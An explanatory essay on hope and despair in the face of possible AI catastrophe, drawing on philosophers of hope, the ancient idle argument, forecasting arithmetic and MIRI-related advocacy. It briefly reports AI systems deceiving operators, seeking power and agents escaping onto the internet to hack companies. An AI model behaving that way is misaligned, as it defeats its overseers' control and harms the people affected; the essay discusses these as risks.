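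Both new sentences are longer than the originals and would look cramped on a placard. Either campaigner could instead write "AI could kill everyone. Congress can still act." This slogan leaves out the dispute over the odds, but it doesn't present the outcome as certain, and a link underneath could lead to the rest.

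## Can someone who thinks catastrophe likely still hope?

A campaigner who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% can honestly tell people that Congress can still act. But she may wonder whether she has any right to hope, or whether hoping at those odds is just refusing to face them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes a standard account on which a person hopes for something if she wants it and thinks it possible but not certain. J. P. Day wrote in 1969 that she need only give it "some degree of probability, however small". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% still sees a 10% chance of avoiding it, so she can hope to avoid it without being an optimist.

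Other definitions require more. In C. R. Snyder's psychological theory, for example, a hopeful person also sees routes to her goal and feels able to follow them. Some philosophers, including Moellendorf and Stockdale, accept that people can hope for very unlikely things but think the hope is rational only if the outcome is likely enough. A 10% chance would probably be enough, while one in a billion might not be.

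### The same odds, but different hopes

In her 2014 book *How We Hope*, the philosopher Adrienne Martin imagines two people with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess (described in Stonestreet's review of the same title). Both have run out of standard treatments and joined a trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan wants a cure as much as Bess does, but he says he joined to help future patients, while she says she joined for the 1% chance. Bess seems to hope more than Alan, and the standard account can't explain why.

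Another philosopher, Ariel Meirav, took the objection further, arguing that two people can have the same wish and give it the same odds, yet one hopes and the other despairs. For example, two colleagues might both put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 90%, but one starts a campaign while the other stops reading the news.

Andrew Chignell thinks that people who consider catastrophe likely may hope or despair depending on what they attend to. Those who hope focus on a good outcome being possible, and those who despair focus on it being unlikely. Meirav thinks the difference lies in how they see whatever the outcome depends on, such as God, nature or other people. Someone who sees it as good will hope, and someone who doesn't will despair. But people hope to win the lottery without thinking that luck is good, and they can hope for justice under a government they consider wicked.

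If Chignell is right, the two colleagues can agree on every fact, so the one who despairs is no more realistic than the one who hopes. But philosophers who add something to the standard account must also show that it isn't wishful thinking, which means believing something because one wants it to be true.

### Picturing a good outcome

Luc Bovens proposed in 1999 that hope also involves mental imagery. In *Hope* (2021), he describes a Lana Del Rey fan who would love to see the singer perform and knows that she might come to town, but hardly ever thinks about it. Bovens says this fan isn't hoping, whereas a fan who wonders which songs Del Rey would sing and whom to take along is hoping.

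Picturing what they want can bring people some relief, strengthen their resolve and help them notice ways to get it. But critics point out that people in despair can picture it too. A widower may imagine every evening that his wife is coming home, without any hope that she will.

Bovens admits that hoping makes wishful thinking harder to resist. Vivid images can make fantasy hard to tell from reality. People also generalise from cases in which hope does improve the odds. Someone who hopes to jump a creek may jump further, but hoping for sunshine at Sunday's picnic doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, the campaigner's hope for a treaty may make her work harder for it, but her hope that an AI system already in use is safe doesn't make it safer.

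This danger may not be universal. The vivid letters from 2050 seemed to make parents think the good future less likely, not more.

Bovens also distinguishes hoping from being hopeful, which involves assuming that things will turn out well. After bad test results, a man at the bedside of someone he loves may still hope she recovers, though he is no longer hopeful. The campaigner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% could describe herself the same way.

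### Acting as if the odds were better

*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit 2004) compares hope to the precautions people take when renovating a house. If a builder quotes $100,000, a sensible owner plans as if the work will cost $110,000. She may still believe the quote, but she acts on the higher figure because running out of money would be so bad.

Pettit thinks hope in its fullest sense works the same way in reverse. A hopeful person acts as if a good outcome had a good chance, to guard against losing heart. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of success if its staff work hard and a 2% chance if they become demoralised. Acting as if success were likely would then add eight percentage points to the campaign's chance of success, even if nobody's beliefs changed. It would also keep the staff from speeding up and slowing down with every piece of news.

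Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because a person can openly admit that she is acting on an assumption she doesn't believe. But he says she may refuse to let anyone take her through the evidence, in case she loses hope. Refusing may do little harm to a patient who has already chosen her treatment, but a campaigner needs the evidence because it might show that she should drop the treaty and try something else.

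It is also dangerous for people responsible for safety to act as if things will go well. An engineer who acts as if her AI system will probably be harmless has less reason to test it. She could follow Pettit's advice when deciding how hard to work, but she should use the real odds when deciding which tests to run.

Martin's simpler objection is that hopeful people usually decide their actual chances are good enough to try, rather than acting as if those chances were better.

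### Treating a small chance as good enough

In Martin's account, Bess should base her estimate of the cure's likelihood on the evidence, and she would be irrational to raise it from 1% to 30%. But the evidence doesn't determine how she should respond to that 1% chance. She may treat it as a licence to make plans, daydream and feel optimistic, as long as doing so serves her other aims. She then counts her wish for a cure as a reason to do these things. If asked to justify this, she could say that staying optimistic is the only way she can cope. Alan, who also puts the chance at 1%, might allow himself only to daydream.

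This account answers the charge of wishful thinking better than Pettit's, because Bess believes the real odds and acts on them. It also allows a small chance to justify some activities and not others. For example, a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe could justify the campaigner in training for a career she would begin in ten years, but not in telling supporters that they are winning.

Stonestreet doubts that hope is always so reasoned. Alan might say he can't help hoping for a cure, even though he thinks he shouldn't. Martin's account can't easily explain this, because she thinks people can't help what they want but are responsible for how they treat the odds. The campaigner may also find herself hoping without having decided to, but she can still ask whether the actions she takes because of that hope are sensible.

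### Hoping well and hoping badly

McGeer (2004), in *The Art of Good Hope*, thinks we should ask how to hope well, rather than whether to hope, because nobody can live a human life without hope. She sees hope as a way of exercising agency at the limits of what people can do. Someone waiting for a friend's test results can't change them, but if she hopes, she stays interested in the future and ready to act when she can.

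McGeer illustrates bad hope with two characters from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Fred Vincy expects to inherit his uncle's property, so he gives up his studies and borrows money. When he can't repay the loan, the friend who guaranteed it loses his family's savings. McGeer calls this wishful hope, because Fred relies on others to make his hopes come true. The banker Nicholas Bulstrode works hard for what he hopes to achieve, but he is so sure he is doing God's work that he conceals the existence of a widow's daughter to get the family fortune. McGeer calls this willful hope. People who hope well understand their own limits, do what they can and help each other to keep going.

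A person who assumes that engineers will make AI safe, and so never asks what they are doing, hopes like Fred. A campaigner who invents statistics because her cause is so important hopes like Bulstrode.

McGeer counts a clear view of the obstacles as part of hoping well, so by her definition good hope can't be wishful thinking. The campaigner still has to find out whether her own view is clear. Even if nobody can live without any hope, it doesn't follow that everyone must hope that humanity will avoid extinction. A father could despair of that and still hope that his daughter passes her exams.

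### Hope without a picture of the future

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote about Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow when they had to give up hunting and move to a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. Crow life had revolved around hunting buffalo and fighting other tribes. A brave warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defend it to the death. On the reservation nobody could even try to do this, because without war it no longer meant anything. "After this nothing happened," Plenty Coups said of the time after the buffalo went away.

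The Crow chief Plenty Coups had a dream that he took to mean his people could survive if they watched and learned from others, as the chickadee does. He acknowledged the devastation they had suffered but refused to despair. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear explains that Plenty Coups's hope was radical because he hoped for a good life for his people when he could no longer say what it would consist of.

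A hope this vague is hard to disprove, so it could easily be wishful thinking. Taylor answers that Plenty Coups responded to his actual situation. He allied with the United States against rival tribes without trusting it. He also urged young Crow to go to university and led delegations to Washington that kept large territories under Crow control. That success doesn't prove his hope was reasonable beforehand, but his reasons for the alliance, which Lear quotes, were realistic.

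Lear's account draws on the Crow, who lost their way of life but survived to build another. It could help someone who expects civilisation to collapse, because survivors might find a way of living that nobody can yet imagine. It offers much less to someone who expects extinction.

### Two forecasters who both say 82%

Whether a person can reasonably hope, and what she should do about it, depends on more than her overall probability of catastrophe. Forecaster A thinks there is a 95% chance of an AI catastrophe if governments don't coordinate internationally to prevent one, and a 30% chance if they do. A puts the chance of coordination at 20%, so the overall risk is

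0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, or 82%.

Forecaster B puts the risk at 82% whatever governments or anyone else does.

| | Risk without coordination | Risk with coordination | Overall risk if coordination has a 20% chance | Overall risk if coordination has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster A** | 95% | 30% | 82% | 69% |
| **Forecaster B** | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A and B both put their p(doom) at 82%. A thinks that every percentage point added to the chance of coordination takes 0.65 points off the risk, while B thinks that nothing anyone does will change it, so only B is a fatalist. B can still hope, since there is an 18% chance of survival, but only in the way that people hope for good weather. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks nobody can change it is also a fatalist.

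The difference between A's 95% risk without coordination and 30% risk with it doesn't measure how much coordination itself would help. Governments might coordinate only if AI progress were slow, and slow progress might be safer anyway. If the risk in a slow world were 50% without an agreement and 30% with one, the agreement would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, not 65. A's figures also don't specify who could bring about coordination. If only two presidents could, an ordinary voter would have little more influence in A's world than in B's.

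People often repeat published figures without the conditions attached to them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. But they had been told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone who answered 70% but expects governments to step in could put the overall risk much lower. After the event, 96% also agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which suggests that few of them were fatalists.

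### The idle argument

Some people are fatalists for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. They think that what will happen will happen, so there is no point in trying to change it. Philosophers in the ancient world knew a version of this as the idle argument. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
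2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The idle argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero noticed that it doesn't depend on fate, since someone could start from the claim that it has always been true, or always been false, that you will recover from an illness. The modern version is that AI either will kill us or won't, so there is no point in calling a senator.

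Chrysippus, a Stoic, believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the idle argument because some events can't happen without others. Laius may be fated to have a son, Oedipus, but he can't have him without sleeping with a woman, and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Likewise, if a patient is fated to recover by calling a doctor, she is also fated to call one. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated".

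The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Even if it is already true that a patient will recover, her recovery may depend on the doctor. Likewise, it may already be true that humanity will survive AI because people will have worked to make it safe.

Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes don't depend on what people do. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a particular day. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor example, because the day Socrates dies depends on what he does. A better example would have been that he will die eventually.

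Chrysippus's reply doesn't show that any particular action will work. Forecaster B could be right about AI, just as there are some illnesses no doctor can cure. But B would need evidence, for example that no agreement could stop dangerous systems from spreading. The fact that the future will be one way or the other doesn't provide that evidence.

The sceptic Carneades also thought the idle argument was careless, and used a different one against the Stoics. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This raises the problem of free will, which Chrysippus's reply doesn't solve. But a person deciding whether to call her senator doesn't have to solve it, because the call can affect the vote even if earlier causes determine her choice.

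### When a warning works

In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. He is furious when his warning leads them to repent and God spares them, making his prediction false.

Something similar could happen to forecaster A. Suppose A's warning frightens governments into coordinating, and no catastrophe follows. A had put the risk at only 30% if governments coordinated, so A would have expected survival in that case. Critics would probably still say that the 82% forecast was absurd.

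Survival would be some evidence against A, and its strength would depend on whether governments coordinated. Suppose a sceptic put the risk at 1% with or without coordination, and a reader thinks A and the sceptic equally likely to be right. If governments coordinate and humanity survives, her confidence in A should fall from 50% to about 41%, because the chance of survival if governments coordinate is 70% under A and 99% under the sceptic's view. If humanity survives without coordination, her confidence in A should fall to about 5%.

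A crank who predicted an alien invasion can always use the same defence and say that his warning scared the aliens off. Forecasters can avoid this suspicion by publishing dated conditional probabilities in advance, so that nobody can invent the condition afterwards.

Extinction warnings are even harder to judge by their record, because people can only look back on warnings that weren't followed by extinction. That is no reason to believe the next warning, but it makes a long list of failed prophecies weaker evidence than it looks.

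A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. If diplomats decided their work was hopeless because of A's 82% forecast, and the chance of coordination fell from 20% to 10%, the risk would rise to 88.5%.

### What is a tiny change in the odds worth?

The nurse is one of 50,000 people calling about the AI licensing bill, and her call cuts the risk of catastrophe by 8 in 100 million on average. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, the reduction in her own risk is worth 80 cents to her, so her own safety gives her little reason to make a five-minute call.

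But the call makes everyone else safer too. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 8 in 100 million saves 640 lives on average (eight billion multiplied by the reduction). Unlike Bostrom's calculation, this leaves out future generations. Even if her call had only a thousandth of that effect, it would save 0.64 of a life on average, which is a lot for five minutes.

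The figure of 640 people is an expected value. The nurse's call will almost certainly make no difference, but there is a minute chance that it will help save everybody.

Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit can justify nearly anything. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another universe. If you think she has a one-in-a-trillion chance of telling the truth, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Some conclude that people should ignore probabilities below a certain size.

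That rule would excuse the nurse, but also the other 49,999 callers, and together they would forgo a 0.4-percentage-point cut in the risk. The stranger's promise is also improbable for a different reason. Her story is incredible, whereas the nurse would be one of many people in an ordinary political effort with a believable chance of success. The nurse can judge the joint effort first and then ask whether she is willing to do her part.

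A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the law's effect this precisely, or even whether it would help. It might drive AI development to a less careful company. If there is a 60% chance that the law would reduce the risk and a 40% chance that it would increase it by the same amount, the call would save 128 lives on average instead of 640. At 50% each, it would save none on average, and if the law is more likely to increase the risk than reduce it, the call would do harm on average. The nurse may do more good by spending an hour finding out whether the bill is good than by making a dozen calls.

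People also need a different motive for acting on small chances than for taking most risks. Bovens thinks hope gives people the courage to take good gambles, which leave them better off in the long run. He borrows an example from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take a hundred, because the chance of losing money overall would then be less than 1 in 2,000. Even if the nurse made a hundred calls, each as useful as the first, the chance that any of them would prevent a catastrophe would be only about 1 in 125,000. She can't expect to see her efforts rewarded, so she needs to think the shared effort is worth joining anyway.

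### When is it reasonable to give up?

A high probability of catastrophe isn't enough reason to give up. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 2% to 1%.

Evidence that a plan won't work is a better reason to give up, but only to give up that plan. Bovens notes that hoping that a partner will stop drinking can keep a person from leaving. Similarly, an AI researcher who keeps hoping that her employer will slow down voluntarily may never campaign for a law requiring it to. Losing that hope could prompt her to start.

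A person can also stop because the work is too demanding, or because she can do more good elsewhere. The nurse can easily spare five minutes. But if the campaign asked her to leave her job and work for it full time, she could reasonably decide that her patients need her more, even if she thought the campaign might succeed.

Someone who has good evidence that nothing will help, as B claims to have, can reasonably turn to other goods. Bess could refuse an experimental drug with a 1% chance of curing her if it would ruin the months she has left, and spend that time with her family while still wanting a cure. The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel gave the example of a sick man who realises that not everything is lost if there is no cure. A person who expects a catastrophe can raise children, look after friends or play music, because these are worth doing even if humanity doesn't last, though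 it makes less sense to plant an oak forest for people to enjoy in 200 years.

Deciding that nothing will help can be comforting, because then there is nothing to do. The philosopher William James asked what proof there is that being fooled by hope is so much worse than being fooled by fear. A tired campaigner should therefore check her reasons for despair as carefully as a cheerful person should check reasons for confidence. If she stops because she sees nothing that would help, she can still ask from time to time whether that has changed.

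## How have people who expect an AI catastrophe talked about hope?

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord used "hope" to mean a probability. They had set out to improve the definition of existential risk and found that their new definition had a positive counterpart.

### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose humanity is sure of a good future worth 100, until a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves people a 5% chance of escaping. If life under the regime is worth nothing, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If people later escape, expected value returns to 100.

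They called a jump like this an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they called the chance of one an existential hope. In a discussion under the post *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, Cotton-Barratt explained that English has no word for the chance of a good thing, and that most people would notice the "catastrophe" in "eucatastrophe".

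A person can see a great deal of existential hope in the world without feeling hopeful. Forecaster A, who put the risk from AI at 82%, thought it would be 30% if governments coordinated. If an agreement itself caused that drop, it would raise the chance of survival from 18% to 70% and easily count as a eucatastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't expect any treaty to raise the chance of survival nearly as much.

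Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should both seek improvements and avert particular threats. They offered no advice on how to keep working when improvement seems very unlikely.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The announcement was a joke, but a colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that he was serious about nearly all the rest of the post. MIRI had not given up or adopted despair as a policy. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and three of the five who replied put the risk at 70% or lower.

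Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He imagined a researcher finding signs that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know how to fix the problem, and the managers would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and their rivals were close behind. Even if two leading companies stopped, he expected another company to destroy the world about a year later.

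Someone who believes humanity has only a minute chance of surviving AI may see little point in working to improve it, since doubling a minute chance leaves it minute. Yudkowsky responded by proposing a goal people could achieve, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

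bits gained = log₂(new odds / old odds)

Moving from 1:99 to 2:98 multiplies the odds by 2.02, a gain of 1.01 bits. The table shows what a gain of exactly one bit does from different starting points.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after gaining one bit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| **1%** | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| **50%** | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| **90%** | 94.7% | 4.7 |

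A researcher who doubles terrible odds therefore earns as much dignity as one who doubles even odds. Bits also add up, so seven projects that each contributed one bit would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 56%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity could in principle mean that nobody died, but he told readers not to get their hopes up.

Measuring progress in bits, or doublings of the odds of survival, is better for morale than for deciding how much an effort is worth. A bit gained from a 50% chance of survival saves about 17 times as many lives on average as a bit gained from 1%. Yudkowsky's own effort tracked the lives he could expect to save rather than the bits. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort mattered most then. For someone choosing between two projects today, though, the two measures give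 the same answer, because the project that raises the chance of survival more also earns more bits.

### The trouble with comforting assumptions

Yudkowsky also expected some readers to have a clever plan that probably wouldn't work. They might argue that everyone dies if the plan fails, so they may as well assume it will succeed.

He replied that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. Suppose she assumes that AI progress will slow down, that the companies will share their safety research, and that her method will work on much larger systems. If each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being true, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are true, and her plan may be worthless if any of them is false.

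Yudkowsky thought that if humanity did survive, it would probably be because something turned out easier than anyone had expected and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to take advantage of it. He added that desperate schemes often do harm and draw resources away from sounder work.

For a similar reason, he rejected lying to keep people calm. Campaigners who hid the odds from their supporters could not expect those supporters to believe them when a real opportunity appeared. He also opposed running through the streets wailing, because it would make everyone who shared the belief look foolish.

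### Did the slogan demoralise people?

Some readers found the post unbearable. One wrote that it brought them to tears. Another said the attitude amounted to giving up and that they would never fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future.

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy but not its name. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game, and a good player plans for drawing one even when it is unlikely. Ladish found "play to your outs" more motivating because it is about playing rather than dying. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation.

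Other readers objected that a card player can work out her outs, whereas nobody knows what would save the world from AI. Someone who mistakes her one idea for the only way out might do something reckless. They argued that even if Ladish's slogan helped most people, the harm done by a few reckless ones could outweigh the benefit, because causing a disaster is much easier than solving alignment. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate worry, but thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem.

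The case for Yudkowsky's version is also psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead of trying whatever has the best chance. One of Ladish's commenters suggested that when two plans seem to have a 0% chance, people may still be able to tell which is more dignified.

Each side could be right about what works for them. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was bad for him but unsure whether his alternative would suit people in general, and a colleague of Yudkowsky's advised readers to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked. A more obvious problem with the slogan is that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. Anyone who hears only the title will probably take it as advice to stop fighting, although Yudkowsky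 argued the opposite in his post.

In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, an Anthropic researcher wrote that despair is neither good in itself nor useful, and offered reasons to think the situation was better than it looked. Unlike Ladish's slogan, these reasons, if sound, should lead a pessimistic reader to lower her estimate of the risk.

### From a technical miracle to a political choice

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was not mainly one of getting people to listen, but by 2024 MIRI was putting much of its effort into doing so. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI said its objective was for the major powers to agree to a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. In between, Yudkowsky had publicly called for a halt. He told an interviewer that he had assumed the idea had no popular support but might have been wrong about that, and that it seemed undignified not even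 to say what should be done.

MIRI chose to be blunt. Its communications manager argued that plenty of other groups already softened the message, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full warning would persuade governments to take drastic action. She admitted that it was hard to measure which articles and interviews worked, so her claim about audiences rested on her judgement.

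Yudkowsky and Soares state their position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but the "if" leaves open whether anyone will build it. If the chance that someone builds it were 60%, and the chance of extinction in that case were 95%, the overall risk would be 57%. A campaign that cut the 60% to 30% would halve the overall risk without making superintelligence any safer.

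*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with current methods, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it.

The second claim needs its own evidence, because even a perfect proof that superintelligence would kill everyone wouldn't show that governments can stop people from building it. Such a proof would give governments a strong motive to try, since no country gains from a machine that kills its citizens, but leaders would have to believe it and be able to catch cheats. A treaty would at least address Yudkowsky's worry from 2022 that if some companies stopped, another would carry on.

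The proposed halt also offers hope only to people who share much of the forecast. One commenter on MIRI's strategy put the chance of extinction below 20%, expected AI to be very good for people alive today, and complained that MIRI's theory made no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another reader replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, as with the climate in 2100. MIRI itself says in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.

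In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting", and called on everyone to help. They reported that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon had praised the book, and that a congressman had held it up in Congress. The book evidently reached people across the political spectrum, though praise doesn't show that it changed what they did.

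### A date for reconsidering

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published three months before the book came out, Valentine (2025) suggested that the online community around Yudkowsky should seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt basically like 2025. Valentine had belonged to that community since 2011 and had already ordered the book. He compared his proposal to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a set level.

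Valentine thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He argued that fear helps people trapped in a burning house, but that people whose house is sinking slowly into quicksand can't stay alarmed for decades and end up exhausted as well as trapped. He blamed the strategy for burnout, deceit and contempt for outsiders, and admitted to faults in his own past.

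He also missed the excitement of 2011, when people around him talked about the good future they wanted to build. He pointed out that a parent who takes a toxic marker from a toddler offers her something else to hold, such as a colourful whisk. He wanted the community to describe what AI going well would look like, and to consider that it might be underestimating how capable and caring the rest of humanity is.

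Valentine's most speculative argument was that some people express wordless distress from very early in life as fear about the world. He said he didn't know whether this was true and that it would be hard to disprove. He also recognised that it wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is, because a distressed person can be worried about a real problem.

A reader objected that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with short timelines thought the crucial period would be around 2032 to 2037, so they expected to be alive and reasonably well in 2028. Suppose someone is evenly split between a theory that gives a 20% chance of catastrophe before 2028 and one that gives none. If no catastrophe happens before 2028, her confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 44%.

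Valentine also described the test in two ways that can give different answers. In one version, the world in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. That already looks unlikely, since by September 2026 Yudkowsky and colleagues had reported that AI agents got out of OpenAI onto the internet and hacked other companies. In the other version, there are more signs of danger by 2028 but no doom. That could easily happen, but it would also happen in the years before a real catastrophe.

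### The apocaloptimist

Daniel Roher was worried about the world his child would grow up in when he directed the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. De Facto Film Reviews' *The AI Doc* explains that the new word in the title combines "apocalypse" and "optimism". The film doesn't make much of a case that things will go well, though the word sounds like a forecast that they will.

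*Movie Review* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the film's argument, which begins with researchers explaining why AI could kill everyone. Ladish, for example, says that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power. Roher panics, then openly asks whether he can find a way to be an optimist. Technology enthusiasts assure him that inventions have made life better throughout history. Mowshowitz points out that this is some evidence for optimism, but it doesn't answer the researchers' arguments about machines smarter than people.

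After interviews about deepfakes, jobs and inequality, the film recommends a narrow path between an unrestrained race and a complete halt. Roher then talks to the heads of three AI companies. After a hopeful montage of babies that seems to be the ending, he asks viewers to call their representatives and press for an international treaty.

Mowshowitz takes the title of Roher's documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, literally, as the story of how Roher became one and why he wanted to. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* likewise found more anxiety than technical rigour in the film. By the end, Roher's optimism amounts to the claim that people can still choose, which could be true even if the researchers are right about the danger.

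The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that viewers had any such choice, because the national security establishment would make the final decisions. "Not with that attitude," Mowshowitz replied. Attitude alone doesn't give anyone influence over security officials. A better reply is that voters have some indirect influence, because elected politicians fund and oversee those officials.

People who fear extinction and people who want to speed AI up both praised the film. Mowshowitz thinks Roher gave each side what it most wanted. If so, viewers may have kept the views they already had, as most viewers of *The Day After* did on nuclear policy. MIRI recommended a course quite different from Roher's narrow path. In its published answers to questions about the film, it said AI would kill everyone if people kept building it.

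### Refusing the terms

In November 2026, MIRI took its warning to the general public with a short film and a website, *Do not accept*. The site imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. One term is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", and after each term the reader learns that she doesn't have to accept it. She can then add her name to a message telling AI companies that she refuses.

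In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user rcc liked the idea of an emotional campaign but thought MIRI's film left out a step. An emotional appeal normally shows people something bad that is happening, makes them feel how bad it is and asks them to help stop it. According to rcc, the film made viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already knew, and then asked them to oppose superintelligence without explaining why it would lead to extinction or even what it is.

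Two readers defended the film. One said that people already distrust AI companies and know the idea from *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when emotion comes before argument. The other thought any advertising was better than none, because people may take silence to mean that hardly anyone cares. rcc answered that ordinary viewers see little connection between the Terminator and the clumsy chatbots on company helpdesks.

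In Witte's model, rcc's viewer never considers the remedy, because she doesn't see how the threat could reach her. The website does more to persuade her. By late November it quoted the 2023 statement on extinction that leading researchers had signed, and described real AI agents that had hacked a company.

But the request has a weakness that rcc didn't mention. The site says that AI companies keep breaking their safety commitments, then asks visitors to sign a message to those same companies. A visitor could reasonably wonder why the companies would listen. The signatures might still impress politicians, and explaining how would give visitors a better reason to sign.

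MIRI asks more of its supporters on a separate page, inviting them to contact their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington that will take place only if 100,000 others also pledge. Because of this condition, people who pledge need not fear marching alone. The condition also makes pledges more valuable while the total is still short, which may reduce free-riding of the kind Cantoni and colleagues seem to have found in Hong Kong. Once the total passes 100,000, though, some people may decide that they aren't needed.

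### Seven projects

Wiblin focused less on refusal and more on how ordinary people could influence governments. The first three of his seven projects are telling friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns, speaking up on social media, and writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives. He told readers to pick one and start that week.

He also gave readers a reason to think that experts couldn't do the work for them. He wrote that somebody is funding bots that flood social media with posts against AI regulation, which could mislead journalists and officials. He argued that AI professionals are too few to correct that impression, and that only ordinary people can show what the public thinks. He was appealing to participative efficacy by telling readers that the joint effort needs their contribution.

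Wiblin's hope depends on a long series of steps in which readers persuade their friends, the public makes AI a top priority, the US government restrains its companies, and China agrees to do the same or the United States stops it. He suggested that the US government could try technical briefings, concessions and threats, with sabotage as a last resort. Polls support his claim that most people already want AI developed more carefully. The later steps are much less certain, and readers who contact their representatives can do little about most of them.

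After an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticized people worried about extinction for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn anxiety and anger into political action. If that is right, a list like Wiblin's may also give frightened people something better to do than lash out. The readers who worried about Ladish's slogan feared that a few desperate people could do great harm.

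### Despair among safety researchers

Nissa Seru also wrote about hope that autumn, but she did not expect politics to work. In *Against Desperation* (2026), she predicted that no meaningful pause would happen and that AI better than top human experts at nearly everything would probably arrive within three years, without the alignment its makers were seeking. She argued that humans could still flourish alongside such systems, and that researchers had made this less likely by treating AI systems as enemies. On her view, people can improve their chances by treating the systems better. But her hope depends on the goodwill of minds that nobody knows how to shape reliably, and many of her readers would think it too late to avoid catastrophe once such systems existed.

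In December, David Africa wrote in *Sky Above Sky* (2026) that many people in AI safety may quietly have lost hope that others will do the right thing. He said they plan on the assumption that AI will arrive soon, that nobody will agree to a pause and that every rival will keep racing. He considered it sensible to plan for bad outcomes, but said these assumptions had hardened into a worldview.

In 2022, Yudkowsky warned people against mistaking a comforting assumption for a fact. Africa's researchers may be making the same mistake with gloomy assumptions. A researcher can prudently design a safety method to work without a treaty, but if she then tells a senator that a treaty is impossible, she is treating her planning assumption as a finding.

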